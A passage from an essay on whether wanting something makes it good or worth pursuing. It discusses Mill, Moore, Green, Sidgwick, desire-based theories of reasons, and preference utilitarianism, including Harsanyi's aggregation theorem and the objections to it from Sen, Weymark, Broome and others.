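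| Count what an informed adviser would want for the person | Griffin's caviar and the traveller's map | No, if the adviser need not be benevolent | The adviser may despise the person |
| Require the adviser to want what is good for the person | The adviser's contempt | Yes | Leaves a person's good unexplained |
| Count only wants for things that require the person to exist (Overvold) | Parfit's stranger and some cases of self-sacrifice | No | Leaves out a team's victory but counts a painful duty |
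| Count only what a person wants for his or her own sake (Barrett) | Parfit's stranger, the parent's concern and wants to do one's duty for others | No, if "for my own sake" describes a basic fact about desire | Leaves that fact unexplained; counts honesty as a benefit to someone who may deny that it is one |
| Require awareness that the want is satisfied (Forrester) | Parfit's stranger and the number of atoms | No | Implies that an undiscovered affair does no harm |
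| Count only wants in the narrow sense (Heathwood) | The last slice of pizza, the smoker, Lois and the addict | No | Choices no longer show how well off people are; the stranger needs a further repair |

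## Whether what is wanted is what ought to be pursued

Even if it is true by definition that people pursue what they want, a claim about what they ought to pursue needs further support. If we knew which of a woman's wants count towards her welfare, we still wouldn't know whether she ought to spend Saturday satisfying them or painting her neighbour's fence.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill tried to show what is desirable from what people desire. He says that questions about ultimate ends are questions about which things are desirable. He argues that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Likewise, he thinks, people's desires are "the sole evidence it is possible to produce" that a thing is desirable. He concludes that because each person desires his own happiness, each person's happiness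 is a good to that person.

Mill also wants to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he has to show that people never desire anything else for its own sake. He admits that they seem to do so. A miser, for example, may want money more and more while he wants the things it buys less and less. Mill answers that money, fame or virtue can become part of a person's happiness, as music can, and that the person then wants it as part of that happiness rather than as a means to it.

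Mill says that whether people desire only what they find pleasant is a question of fact, which they can answer by observing themselves and others. But he adds that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are, strictly speaking, two names for the same psychological fact. That claim could be a discovery about the mind or a decision about how to use words, and if it is a decision about words, observation could not settle the question.

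### Desired and worth desiring

When Mill moves from "desired" to "desirable", he may be defining "desirable" as "desired", or he may mean "worth desiring" and be offering people's desires as evidence of what is worth desiring. His comparison with "visible" suggests the first reading, since "visible" just means "able to be seen". His use of the word "evidence" suggests the second. So does his warning that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense of "prove", since the proof would be easy if "desirable" meant "desired".

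G. E. Moore read Mill as giving a definition. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he objects that "desirable" is like "detestable", not "visible". "Detestable" means what people ought to detest, not what they can detest. He points out that the Prayer Book refers to good desires, which would be an odd phrase if every desire were for something good. Mill himself writes of better and nobler objects of desire.

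Later in the chapter, Moore sets out what follows if "I ought to desire" means only "I do desire". Mill wants to say that we ought to desire something because we do desire it. On that meaning, this becomes "we do desire it because we do desire it", which Moore calls "a mere tautology". Strictly, the tautology is "if we desire it, we desire it". With "because", the sentence is an empty explanation. Either way, a man who asks whether he ought to want a bigger house learns only that he wants one. Moore concludes that Mill set out to discover what we ought to do but has left himself able to tell us only what we do.

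This objection succeeds against the definition but not against the appeal to evidence. If desires are evidence, "people desire it, so it is probably worth desiring" is a real inference, and its conclusion could be false. But we would still have to show that desires are good evidence. Moore raises this difficulty in *Metaphysical Ethics*, another chapter of the same book, against philosophers who start from what people will. To use one property as a sign of goodness, we would have to find many things that have the property and show independently that they are good. By then we would have answered much of the question the sign was meant to help us answer.

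Mill could reply that there is no other evidence, since nobody could be convinced that something was an end if no one treated it as one. That may be true, but it concerns what will convince people, and a claim can be true even when people are hard to convince of it.

Even if desires are evidence, not every want in the broad sense is. Mill distinguishes desire from will. He says that a man of settled virtue may keep a promise out of habit, without any thought of pleasure, and so will the act without necessarily desiring it for itself. Mill adds that we have no reason to presume something good in itself just because it results from habit. His evidence therefore consists of wants in something close to the narrow sense, and the definition of the ultimate end can't provide that evidence.

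### Open questions, and water

Moore had a more general argument against defining "good", now called the open question argument. He says in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that whatever definition someone offers, we can always meaningfully ask whether the thing it describes is good. A person who understands every word can sensibly ask "He wants it, but is it good?", whereas "He is an unmarried man, but is he a bachelor?" is a silly question.

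Moore applies the argument to a more sophisticated definition, that a good thing is one we desire to desire. If we desire to desire A, we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire A. Under this definition, the question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", and Moore thinks it is obvious that nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Sidgwick had already used the argument against Bentham and Herbert Spencer, but only in passing.

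Moore also argues from disagreement. Suppose one philosopher says that "good" means "pleasant" and another says that it means "desired". If the second proves that people desire many things besides pleasure, he has proved something about psychology, but he hasn't refuted the first, who never said that "good" had anything to do with desire. Both think they disagree about how to live, but they don't if each is only reporting how people use a word.

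Mises's comparison with geometry shows a weakness in the open question argument. Pythagoras's theorem seems open to doubt until someone works it out, even though the meanings of the words already settle it. This point helps defend a complicated definition of "good", such as one about what a person would want after a perfect forecast, but it is much less help with "good means wanted", where there is hardly anything to work out.

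The standard reply to Moore is that two terms can differ in meaning and still name one property. People in the seventeenth century knew what "water" meant, but not that water is H₂O. They could have doubted that it was without any confusion about words, even though water and H₂O are the same substance. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame (2011) put the objection in terms of the sense and reference of predicates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore did not allow for this possibility because he either did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property or assumed that whatever is true of one is true of the other.

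He came close to considering such a case when he said that the light vibrations physicists connect with yellow are not what we mean by "yellow". Someone who makes the reply can agree, and say that the vibrations may still be what we are talking about.

The reply also removes the charge of tautology, because "it is good because people want it" could be informative in the way that "it is water because it is H₂O" is. But chemists had to discover what water is made of, and they might have found something else, so a defender who makes this reply has given up the claim that a definition settles the matter. Peter Railton's theory of the informed adviser belongs to this tradition, since he relied on what his account could explain rather than on what people already mean by "good".

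A defender also has more to prove than Mill, who treated being wanted only as evidence of being good. Evidence can mislead, but if being good and being wanted are the same property, everything anyone wants must be good. Feldman's terrorist, who wants to see children suffer, is an obvious difficulty. The defender may say that their suffering is good only for him, but that leaves open whether anyone, including the terrorist, ought to pursue it.

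### Green's moral agent

T. H. Green, an Oxford philosopher, defined the good in terms of desire without making pleasure the object of desire. In *Good and Moral Good*, a chapter of his *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883), he says that what good things have in common is that they satisfy some desire. A thing is pleasant because it is good, and not the other way round, since the pleasure comes from satisfying a desire the person already had. Butler had made a similar point about appetite and enjoyment. Green thinks all satisfaction of desire brings pleasure, so his notion of satisfaction must include feeling satisfied. The woman whose photographs reached her brother without her knowledge did not satisfy a desire in his sense.

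Green then needs to distinguish what is truly good from what only seems good. A hedonist can say that an apparent good is a pleasure outweighed by the pain it brings. Green says instead that the moral good is what satisfies the desire of a moral agent, and that the true good is an end in which such an agent's effort "can really find rest". If a man works for a promotion and is soon restless again after getting it, the promotion was not such an end.

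Sidgwick objects to Hobbes that getting what we desire may disappoint us. This objection doesn't work against Green, because a thing that disappoints a man doesn't satisfy him in Green's sense. The prudent man who stops wanting fine weather is a harder case for Green. If everybody in a rainy town stopped wanting fine weather, it would satisfy no desire there, but they could still think it would be good.

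Sidgwick also thought that a person's calm desire for his own good on the whole has authority, so that he rationally ought to aim at that good even when another desire conflicts with it. A list of the desires that a thing would satisfy does not include any such requirement. Green may have meant his reference to a moral agent to provide it, but whether it does depends on what a moral agent is.

Moore argues that if "good" is just another name for "satisfying the desire of a moral agent", Green's conclusions follow but are not about ethics. If the two are different, Moore says, the conclusions may be true, but Green has given no reason to believe them. Moore overlooks the possibility that the two phrases differ in meaning but name one property. Green would still need to argue that they name the same property, and Moore thinks he never tried.

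Green's general definition of the good is not circular, because "satisfies some desire" does not contain the word "good". His definition of the moral good avoids circularity only if we can say what a moral agent is without mentioning the moral good. It is circular if a moral agent is someone who aims at what is morally good, but not if a moral agent is any being that can stand back from its desires and ask which to act on.

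But this second description doesn't specify where such a being would find rest. One might find it in prayer and another in running a large company, while Hobbes would say that no living person finds it anywhere. So the definition is empty until someone describes the agent in more detail, much as Aquinas's concept of an ultimate end did not settle whether to look for it in riches or in God. That added detail could be false, and it contains the ethical content. Because we already think that running a large company is not the best life, we may be tempted to describe the agent as one who would never be content with it. That would make the definition circular after all.

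### "My own good"

Sidgwick discusses the statement "My own Good is my only reasonable ultimate end". He thinks that for modern thinkers it is more than a tautology, even when "Good" means whatever it is ultimately reasonable to aim at. It looks like one because substituting the definition seems to give "what it is ultimately reasonable for me to aim at is my only reasonable ultimate end", which nobody could deny.

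The words "my own" prevent this. Sidgwick defines a person's own good on the whole as what that person would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he considered only his own existence. He defines good without qualification as what a rational being would desire if he were equally concerned for all existence. If we substitute the definition of "my own good", the statement becomes "the only thing it is reasonable for me to aim at is what it would be reasonable to aim at if I considered only myself".

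What a person wants may well not be what he ought to pursue. Suppose a man has a ticket for a concert, and his neighbour needs a lift to hospital. If he considered only himself, he would go to the concert, but there is also the neighbour to consider. Sidgwick says that if there were only one sentient being in the universe, it would be reasonable for that being to aim only at its own happiness. He sees no inconsistency in adding that, as things are, it may be reasonable for a person to give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of others.

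Sidgwick thinks the ancient Greeks sometimes confused these two points of view. They could judge that a hero who gave up a happy life for a painful death out of duty had done what was good for himself. For people who use "his own good" this way, to mean whatever he has most reason to do, Sidgwick's statement is close to a tautology.

The word "only" adds content too. Green and another Oxford philosopher, F. H. Bradley, accused Sidgwick of making "pleasure is the ultimate good" a tautology. Sidgwick took pleasure to be desirable consciousness, and he used both "desirable" and "good" for what people ought to desire, so the sentence seems to mean that people ought to desire the consciousness they ought to desire. He answered that saying pleasure is the only good is not a tautology, and his own examples support him. A man may prefer freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude, even if servitude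 would be pleasanter, because he hates being subject to another's will. He may be wrong to think freedom worth having apart from how it feels, but he doesn't contradict himself.

In a section of *Hedonism* on egoism, Moore argues that "my own" adds nothing intelligible to "good", because the goodness of a thing can't belong to me even when the thing does. If it is good that I have the thing, then it is simply good, and everyone else has as much reason as I do to see that I get it. Moore therefore calls Sidgwick's phrase "an ultimate rational end for himself" a contradiction in terms. An egoist who says that each man's happiness is the only rational end is claiming that many different things are each the only good thing.

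Moore is right that nobody can hold the egoist's view if "rational end" means "part of what is good for the universe", but whether it means that is the point in dispute. Moore considers four things that "good for him" might mean, including that the thing belongs only to the person and that the person thinks it good. Sidgwick's definition, in terms of what would be reasonable if only one person's existence counted, is intelligible but is not among the four. Moore can still ask why anybody should act as if other people did not exist. An egoist has to answer that question, and cannot do so by pointing to the meaning of "my own good".

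The same applies if he replaces "my own good" with "the satisfaction of my wants". Someone who wants to help his neighbour can satisfy that want by driving to the hospital, but if he doesn't want to help, the definition of an ultimate end doesn't imply that he has no reason to go.

### Mud and radios

Some philosophers think that a reason to do something must depend on a want. Finlay writes in *Responding to Normativity* that when someone asks "Why should I?", few answers seem more natural than "Because I want to". The man who goes to work for the sake of his home gave that answer when he had no others left.

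In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described someone who wants a saucer of mud for no particular reason. She thought we can't make sense of such a want until we know what the person sees in the mud. *On Desiring the Desirable* quotes her claim that a man must "see what he wants under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong that the mud has this feature, but the feature must really be a form of good.

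In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling illustrates the view that a chain of "what for?" questions ends with an answer that describes the thing as desirable, such as "I enjoy it" or "it is healthy". A farmer on his way to market wants to buy a Jersey cow, and when we ask what for, he says that any farm like his could do with one. It would be absurd to then ask what he wants with it. "It is a good thing to have" does not end the chain in this way, because it implies that there is a reason without giving one, and "because I want it" is even less informative.

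Gosling doubts that every chain ends in this way. On holiday abroad, he looks for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If asked what the good of breakfast is, he can think of something, but he had never considered it before. He just has breakfast in the morning. Gosling finds it plausible that, as Anscombe might say, he isn't acting on fully worked-out reasons, but we still have no trouble understanding him. The man with the mud may puzzle us partly because so few people want mud.

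We can understand why someone did something without thinking he had a good reason to do it. In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, Heathwood gives the example of a parent who hits a child for spilling her milk. The spilt milk explains the blow but does not justify it. Philosophers call reasons that justify an action "normative reasons".

Warren Quinn imagines a man who is disposed to turn on radios. The disposition explains why he turns them on, but Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree with Quinn that it gives him no reason to. They stress that the man is not acting by reflex, since he will go into a room if he believes there are radios in it, but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives. Yet when he asks himself why he does this, he can find nothing in its favor. He doesn't enjoy it, he doesn't want to listen to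 anything, and he knows about his disposition only from watching what he does. Smithies and Weiss argue that we have a reason, in the sense that bears on whether we are acting rationally, only if reflection could make it rational to believe that we have one.

They conclude that wants give reasons only if they dispose us to feel attracted or averse to things. Such wants are close to wants in the narrow sense. If they are right, the broad sense that protects the claim about action is too broad to support a claim about reasons. The woman who painted the fence out of duty wanted to paint it in the broad sense, but her reason, if she had one, was probably her promise.

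Other philosophers deny that even attraction gives reasons. On their view, the reason always lies in something valuable about the thing wanted. *Desiring Thisness* (2008) describes a case that Ruth Chang used against them. Someone choosing between two identical cans in a supermarket may just feel like having a particular one. If this feeling gives the shopper a reason to take that can over the other, the reason can't come from the cans' features, which are the same. Chang's opponents can answer that nobody needs a reason to prefer one can, or that the reason is the small pleasure of following the feeling.

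A desire-based theory of reasons goes much further than Chang's example. Heathwood describes it as the view that every normative reason comes from a desire the person has, or would have after deliberating rationally from his current desires. Here "desire" covers anything that motivates. Bernard Williams, a leading defender of the theory, argued that people must at least sometimes be able to act for a reason, and that a consideration could never move someone who wouldn't care about it however well he deliberated.

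Williams also suggested that this is all we could mean by saying that someone has a reason. Moore's question applies to this claim about meaning, since we can ask whether a man has any reason to do what he would want to do after deliberating. Other defenders make a claim like the one about water and H₂O, that the pull of a reason may just be the pull of a desire, because no other natural fact seems to have any. But the man with the radios is moved by his disposition as effectively as by any desire, though he feels no attraction. If he has no reason to turn on radios, then being moved to do something is not enough to give someone a reason to do it.

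Someone who thinks all reasons rest on desires can answer in several ways. He can agree with Smithies and Weiss that only attraction counts, but he then has to explain reasons of duty another way. He can say that the man would lose his strange disposition if he deliberated rationally. But learning more about radios need not remove it, and if deliberation is supposed to remove every pointless want, we need to know what makes a want pointless. Or he can accept that the man has a reason, but one so weak that almost anything would outweigh it. This last answer is consistent, but it is hard to see why the man would have even a weak reason.

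Critics also object that these theories make all reasons arbitrary. If a desire is the ultimate source of a reason, there can be no further reason for having that desire, and it is hard to see why anyone should act on it. A defender can reply that justifications have to stop somewhere on any view. A critic who says that knowledge is good in itself may have no answer when asked why. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, asks again whether reason can criticise what people want for its own sake, and rejects the answer he gave in an earlier book. He now looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent.

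The two sides disagree most sharply about a man who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond, feels no sympathy, and could not come to care through any amount of rational deliberation. Those who base reasons on value say he has a reason to wade in, because surviving would be good for the child. On a desire-based theory, he has no such reason unless saving the child would serve something he wants. Williams was willing to call such a man cruel, but not to say that he was ignoring a reason he had.

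## How utilitarians add up the wants of different people

The man at the pond wants to stay dry, and the drowning child wants to live. Preference utilitarians hold that everyone ought to do whatever most fully satisfies people's wants, no matter whose they are, so they would tell the man to wade in whether or not he cares about the child. But the claim that each person seeks to satisfy his own wants does not imply that the man ought to help. If that claim is true, he and the child are each pursuing their own wants, and we don't yet know whether he has any reason to help.

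Mill crossed this gap in a single sentence of his proof, which Greaves quotes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Having argued that your happiness is good for you and mine for me, he concluded that everyone's happiness taken together is "a good to the aggregate of all persons". But an aggregate of persons never has to decide whether to wade into a pond. To reach the utilitarian conclusion about the man, we have to add at least three premises:

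- The satisfaction of a person's wants is good, and not only good for that person. An egoist denies this.
- One situation is better than another if the total satisfaction of wants in it is greater. Someone who cares about equality may deny this, because a large total can leave some people with very little.
- Everyone ought to bring about the best situation they can. Someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise merely to raise the total denies this.

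For a long time, utilitarians said little to defend adding up good and bad effects across people. Bentham told his readers to "sum up" an act's good and bad effects on everyone, but Greaves finds no argument for summing in his work. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, say that Mill, Sidgwick and R. M. Hare also took it for granted. They credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it.

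### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries meet the conditions for maximising expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. By society's preferences he meant somebody's moral preferences about what should happen to everyone. He linked the two by assuming that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are.

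Write Uᵢ(p) for the expected utility of lottery p to person i. According to Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, it follows that there are fixed weights a₁, a₂, …, aₙ such that society prefers p to q exactly when

a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) > a₁U₁(q) + … + aₙUₙ(q)

So social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Some of the weights could be negative, since a society that preferred whatever its members disliked would still be indifferent whenever all of them were. We can rule out negative weights by requiring society to prefer p to q whenever somebody prefers p and nobody prefers q.

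Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why the theorem holds with an example of dividing fruit between two people, and the same reasoning works for drinks. The woman in the café gives tea a utility of 1, coffee 0.7 and water 0. A friend who also likes tea best and water least, but gives coffee only 0.4, joins her. S(coffee, water) is the social utility of her having coffee while he has water, on a scale where S(tea, tea) is 1 and S(water, water) is 0.

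Now compare two ways of using a coin. In one, both get coffee if it lands heads and both get water if it lands tails. In the other, she gets coffee and he gets water on heads, and the reverse on tails. Either way, each of them has an even chance of coffee or water, so both are indifferent, and society must be too:

½S(coffee, coffee) + ½S(water, water) = ½S(coffee, water) + ½S(water, coffee)

Since S(water, water) is 0,

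S(coffee, coffee) = S(coffee, water) + S(water, coffee)

The social utility of the pair of drinks is therefore the sum of a part for her and a part for him. To find her part, we use her indifference between coffee and a 0.7 chance of tea. If he has water in any case, he doesn't mind which she gets, so society doesn't either, and S(coffee, water) is 0.7 × S(tea, water). By the same reasoning, S(water, coffee) is 0.4 × S(water, tea). Writing a₁ for S(tea, water) and a₂ for S(water, tea), we get

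S(coffee, coffee) = 0.7a₁ + 0.4a₂

The weight a₁ measures how good it is that she has tea while he has water, on a scale where tea for both is 1. The proof does not determine whether a₁ is 0.5 or 0.9.

Someone who values equality might object to the step with the coin and think the first arrangement better, even though neither friend minds. The first arrangement treats the two friends alike however the coin lands, while the second always gives one coffee and the other water. Greaves counts this objection as a principled reason to reject Harsanyi's condition.

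In *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?*, a chapter in the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, John Broome raises a different objection. Harsanyi's proof assumes that everyone agrees about probabilities, and in practice people don't. Suppose Anna is fairly sure that Scotland will leave the United Kingdom, Ben is fairly sure that it won't, and they bet a bottle of wine on it. Both prefer the bet to no bet, so if society should respect unanimous preferences, it should prefer the bet too. But whoever wins, the only result is that a bottle changes hands. If a bottle does as much good in one house as in the other, society should be indifferent to the bet, however likely independence is. Broome concludes that we should respect unanimous preferences only when they are between outcomes that involve no uncertainty. The argument with the coin then fails, and a utilitarian must justify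 adding on some basis other than people's preferences. Broome thinks Harsanyi's reasoning works better when applied to what is good for people rather than to what they prefer.

### Two policies and a change of scale

Even if we accept Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem does not tell a government what to do. Suppose it has to choose between two policies, and only Anna and Ben are affected:

| | Anna's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Sum with Ben's scale multiplied by ten |
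|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Policy Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

X has the higher total in the first sum, and Y has the higher total in the second. In decision theory, the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so Ben's scale can be changed in this way. He prefers Y on either scale and would accept exactly the same gambles.

This is not a contradiction in the theorem. If society prefers X, and we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, we have to divide his weight by ten to describe the same preference. But we can only do that if we already know what society prefers. On the original scales, if Anna's weight is 1 and Ben's is b, society prefers X when

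0.6 + 0.4b > 0.4 + 0.5b

which means that b is less than 2. To prefer X is therefore to judge that a unit on Ben's scale counts for less than twice a unit on Anna's. Nothing that either of them prefers for his or her own life bears on that judgement.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can always choose the individual scales so that the weights disappear and social utility is a plain sum. We would then be comparing people through our choice of scales instead of through the weights, as we also would if we set everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. If we did this for the two people who rank three holidays identically, we would be judging that as much is at stake for the one who dreams of Cardiff as for the other.

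### The objection of Sen and Weymark

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark object that even if we could settle the weights, society may still not be adding up welfare, because the utilities in the theorem represent preferences between lotteries.

The café example shows the difficulty, since coffee could have a utility of 0.7 for the woman while giving her only half the pleasure of tea. If two people like her have equal weights, coffee for both has a social utility of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, while tea for one and water for the other has 1. If welfare is pleasure, total welfare is the same in both cases, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 + 0. A classical utilitarian would therefore be indifferent, but a society that adds utilities prefers coffee for both. In the general version that Fleurbaey and colleagues describe, each person's welfare might be the cube of his utility. Society would then be maximising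 a weighted sum of the cube roots of welfare, rather than the sum of welfare that utilitarians had in mind.

Harsanyi replied, in a passage Greaves quotes, that Sen wanted society to act exactly as a utilitarian would while refusing to call the numbers welfare, which he called an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had a good excuse. In her view, earlier utilitarians could say that one life was better for someone than another, but their term "well-being" did not specify any one way of measuring how much better. If so, Harsanyi could not have confused utility with some other exact quantity that they meant. He proposed one way of making their doctrine precise, and then argued that the result was true.

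Broome defends the same measure by comparing it to a pair of scales. If someone would accept two chances of getting water instead of coffee in return for one chance of getting tea instead of coffee, we would naturally say that the gain matters twice as much to her as the loss. We could use the squares of these numbers, just as we could use the squares of weights in pounds, but that would be odd.

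This is a good reply for someone who thinks that welfare depends on preferences and has no other way of measuring their strength. It is much less useful to a hedonist, who thinks that the woman's pleasure in coffee really is half her pleasure in tea, or to Heathwood, who measures welfare by the strength of attraction. The reply also makes another claim true by definition, that nobody can be cautious about his own welfare. If the risks a person would run for a benefit determine its size, caution just makes the safe option count as a larger benefit. Broome accepts this, and accepts that the definition has moral consequences. Suppose that getting tea rather than water counts as an equal benefit for everyone. Giving coffee to someone who would otherwise have water will then count for more when that person is nervous about gambles, even if a bolder person would enjoy the coffee just as much.

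Greaves defends only Harsanyi's way of measuring welfare within one life. She agrees with his critics that Harsanyi's theorem establishes a weighted utilitarianism, and she sets aside the question of where the weights come from.

### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences determine what is good for that person (the principle of preference autonomy), so he looked for the weights in preferences too. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. If the observer's preferences meet the usual conditions, he will rank policies by the average of everyone's utility. To choose between policies X and Y, he has to compare being Anna under each policy with being Ben under each. If he can do that, his own utility scale covers both of them.

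Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate extended preferences with two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Someone has an extended preference if, for example, they would rather be Makena, with her tastes, eating meat than be Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish.

It is not obvious that anyone can have such a preference, since Makena could not have been Laurence. Greaves and Lederman reply with a case from the philosopher John Perry. In a supermarket, he knows that someone is spilling sugar but does not know that he is the one. When he finds out, he learns something about himself that he could not have expressed just by using his name. If we can have beliefs of this kind, they argue, we can also have such preferences. It also does not matter that Makena knows she will never be Laurence, because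 people can prefer what they know will not happen, just as a sick man can prefer to be well.

The harder problem is that different people have different extended preferences. Harsanyi thought that ultimately they do not. If one person would rather be an adventurer who loves adventure, and another would rather be a quiet man who loves quiet, something caused them to differ. Harsanyi argued that if we include those causes in the description of each life, everyone will rank the lives in the same way. Broome replies that this is a mistake, because people will go on differing after they learn what made them differ. He would rather be a philosopher with a philosopher's values than an economist with an economist's, and no doubt many economists would prefer the opposite.

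In a practical case, Harsanyi proceeded differently. To compare his own benefit from a new car with a friend's benefit from a new sailing boat, he proposed asking how much he would get out of the boat if he had his friend's skill and interest in sailing. Broome points out that Harsanyi is here trying to work out how good the boat would be for such a person. This method assumes that there is an answer before Harsanyi forms any preference.

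Greaves and Lederman find a deeper problem, which would remain even if we had a fair way of combining everyone's extended preferences. They discuss Olga, who prefers an academic life, and Neil, who prefers banking. Each would choose the same career in the other's place, even with the other's tastes. Suppose, to fill in the story, that Olga would make the better banker and Neil the better academic, and that everyone agrees about this and prefers the more successful life within each career. We then have four comparisons:

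- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because everyone would rather be her.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because everyone would rather be him.

Together, they imply that Olga as an academic is better off than herself. Yet we used only two principles: people's preferences determine what is better for them in their own lives, and comparisons between people should respect unanimous preferences.

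To avoid this problem, a defender might require rational people to accept each person's preferences about his or her own life. Olga would then have to agree that being Neil is better with a bank job. But she disagrees just because she thinks little of what bankers want, and she is neither misinformed about banking nor inconsistent in her preferences.

The defender might instead say that a rational, informed person never prefers a worse life. But if rational people can still disagree, this view implies that whenever they disagree about two lives, neither life is better and the two are not equally good. If even one such person regarded education as a curse, we could not say that anyone was better off for having more of it.

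If the defender goes further and requires rational preferences to match the facts about welfare completely, everyone will agree, but the theory no longer explains those facts. On this theory, one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people are rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, while defining rational people as those who believe mathematical truths. The appeal to a benevolent adviser is similarly circular, because such an adviser wants whatever is good for you.

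Ken Binmore expects extended preferences to converge for a different reason. As Broome explains, Binmore thinks people copy the attitudes of those who do well in bargaining, so in the long run everyone will compare people in the same way. His mathematics implies that people will come to treat the preferences of the powerful as more intense, so a utilitarian division will give the powerful most of the goods. Broome objects that this would at best explain why people come to hold certain beliefs about welfare, without giving them any reason to think those beliefs true.

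Broome concludes that a utilitarianism based only on preferences fails. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up extended preferences, but they mention two other ways to compare people. One uses the structure of each person's ranking, for instance by treating two people as equally well off if each is in his or her tenth-best situation. This has the same weakness as running every scale from 0 to 1. The other accepts as a basic fact that some people want things more than others do. For example, we say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does, and we often seem to be right.

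If that remark is about how the children feel, it will not cover everything people prefer. Broome would rather earn £120,000 a year than £119,950, and £119,950 than £119,900, but he says he hasn't time to experience these preferences. A desire theorist who counts only wants in the narrow sense can leave out most such preferences, but then needs evidence of how strongly people are attracted to things, which the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem do not provide.

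### Barry's more modest claim

Someone who doubts that we can add up wants may still think it good to satisfy them. In *Rationality and Want-Satisfaction*, another chapter of the volume, the political philosopher Brian Barry argues that, given the wants people actually have, it is better if one person's wants are more fully satisfied, as long as nobody else's are satisfied less. This claim doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

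Rawls argued that anyone who values the satisfaction of wants must be ready to give up his attachments for others that are easier to satisfy. Barry answers with a football supporter who wants his team to win. A philosopher might advise him to support a better team, but someone who changed sides whenever his team was losing would not be a supporter. It makes sense to want one's existing wants satisfied without wanting to become someone easier to please. Barry therefore refuses to use his claim to compare situations in which people want different things.

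The social theorist Jon Elster raised a different worry, about people who want little because they expect little. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster asked why a fair distribution should take account of preferences formed this way. Barry replies that the fox rejects only the grapes he can't reach, and would happily eat any others. Even if the fox came to think all grapes were sour, Barry argues, it would be a waste to give him some. He says the same about a woman who, after years of housework, gets satisfaction only from a spotless house. Given the wants she has, she is better off if she can keep the house clean, though we may think it a pity that she does not want more.

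This answers Elster's objection to satisfying such wants, but adding them up is still a worry, because a government that maximised total satisfaction might give less to people who had learned to want little because they were poor. Barry agrees that this is a strong objection, and says that it applies to every theory on which we should maximise a total. He rejects such theories, and thinks that justice requires a fair distribution of rights, opportunities and resources, whatever people do with them.

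Barry admits that he doesn't know how to prove that satisfying wants is valuable, except by pointing out that each of us thinks so in our own case. This is the same kind of evidence Mill gives, and it is weaker for wants in the broad sense, since few people would think the world better because Quinn's man had found another radio to turn on. Barry's claim also doesn't settle cases where one person gains and another loses. We can't use it to choose between policies X and Y, or even to show that the man should wade into the pond, since getting wet is a loss to him.

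## The reply that no better account is available

Barry could not prove that satisfying wants is valuable, and many defenders of the definition think that nobody should expect a proof. They reply that every account of an ultimate end has to stop justifying itself somewhere, so the best one stops at the least arbitrary place. A hedonist has to tell a man who cares more about his daughter's home than about his own pleasure that he is mistaken, while someone who stops at wants can accept whatever end the man already has.

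This reply has to be about what is good for people or what they ought to pursue, since "because I want it" adds no further end to the ones they actually pursue. The fact that justification has to stop somewhere doesn't favour any one account, because "What is good about getting what I want?" is as sensible a question as "What is good about pleasure?" A defender of the definition therefore needs other arguments to show that wants are a better place to stop.

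### Preference autonomy

One argument appeals to the principle that Harsanyi called preference autonomy. In a passage Heathwood quotes, Harsanyi wrote that in deciding what is good for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives two reasons for defining people's interests by their own preferences. The first is that it would be morally unacceptable to ask a competent adult to live by our values instead of his own. The second is that we would need an argument that our values are a better standard for judging his interests, and Harsanyi finds it hard to imagine such an argument. His example is Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history because it attracts him more. An observer may rightly say that Peter has overestimated his talent or his job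 prospects. But if the observer says that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, and Peter doesn't care about that, Harsanyi doubts that any rational argument could show that Peter should care.

The moral reason supports a rule about how to treat people. A hedonist can accept that rule, because what is good for someone and what we may make him do are separate questions. The hedonist may believe that Peter would be happier as a mathematician and still think it wrong to push him. Harsanyi himself says that we have no right to use force to stop an alcoholic from drinking, but no duty to buy him another drink either.

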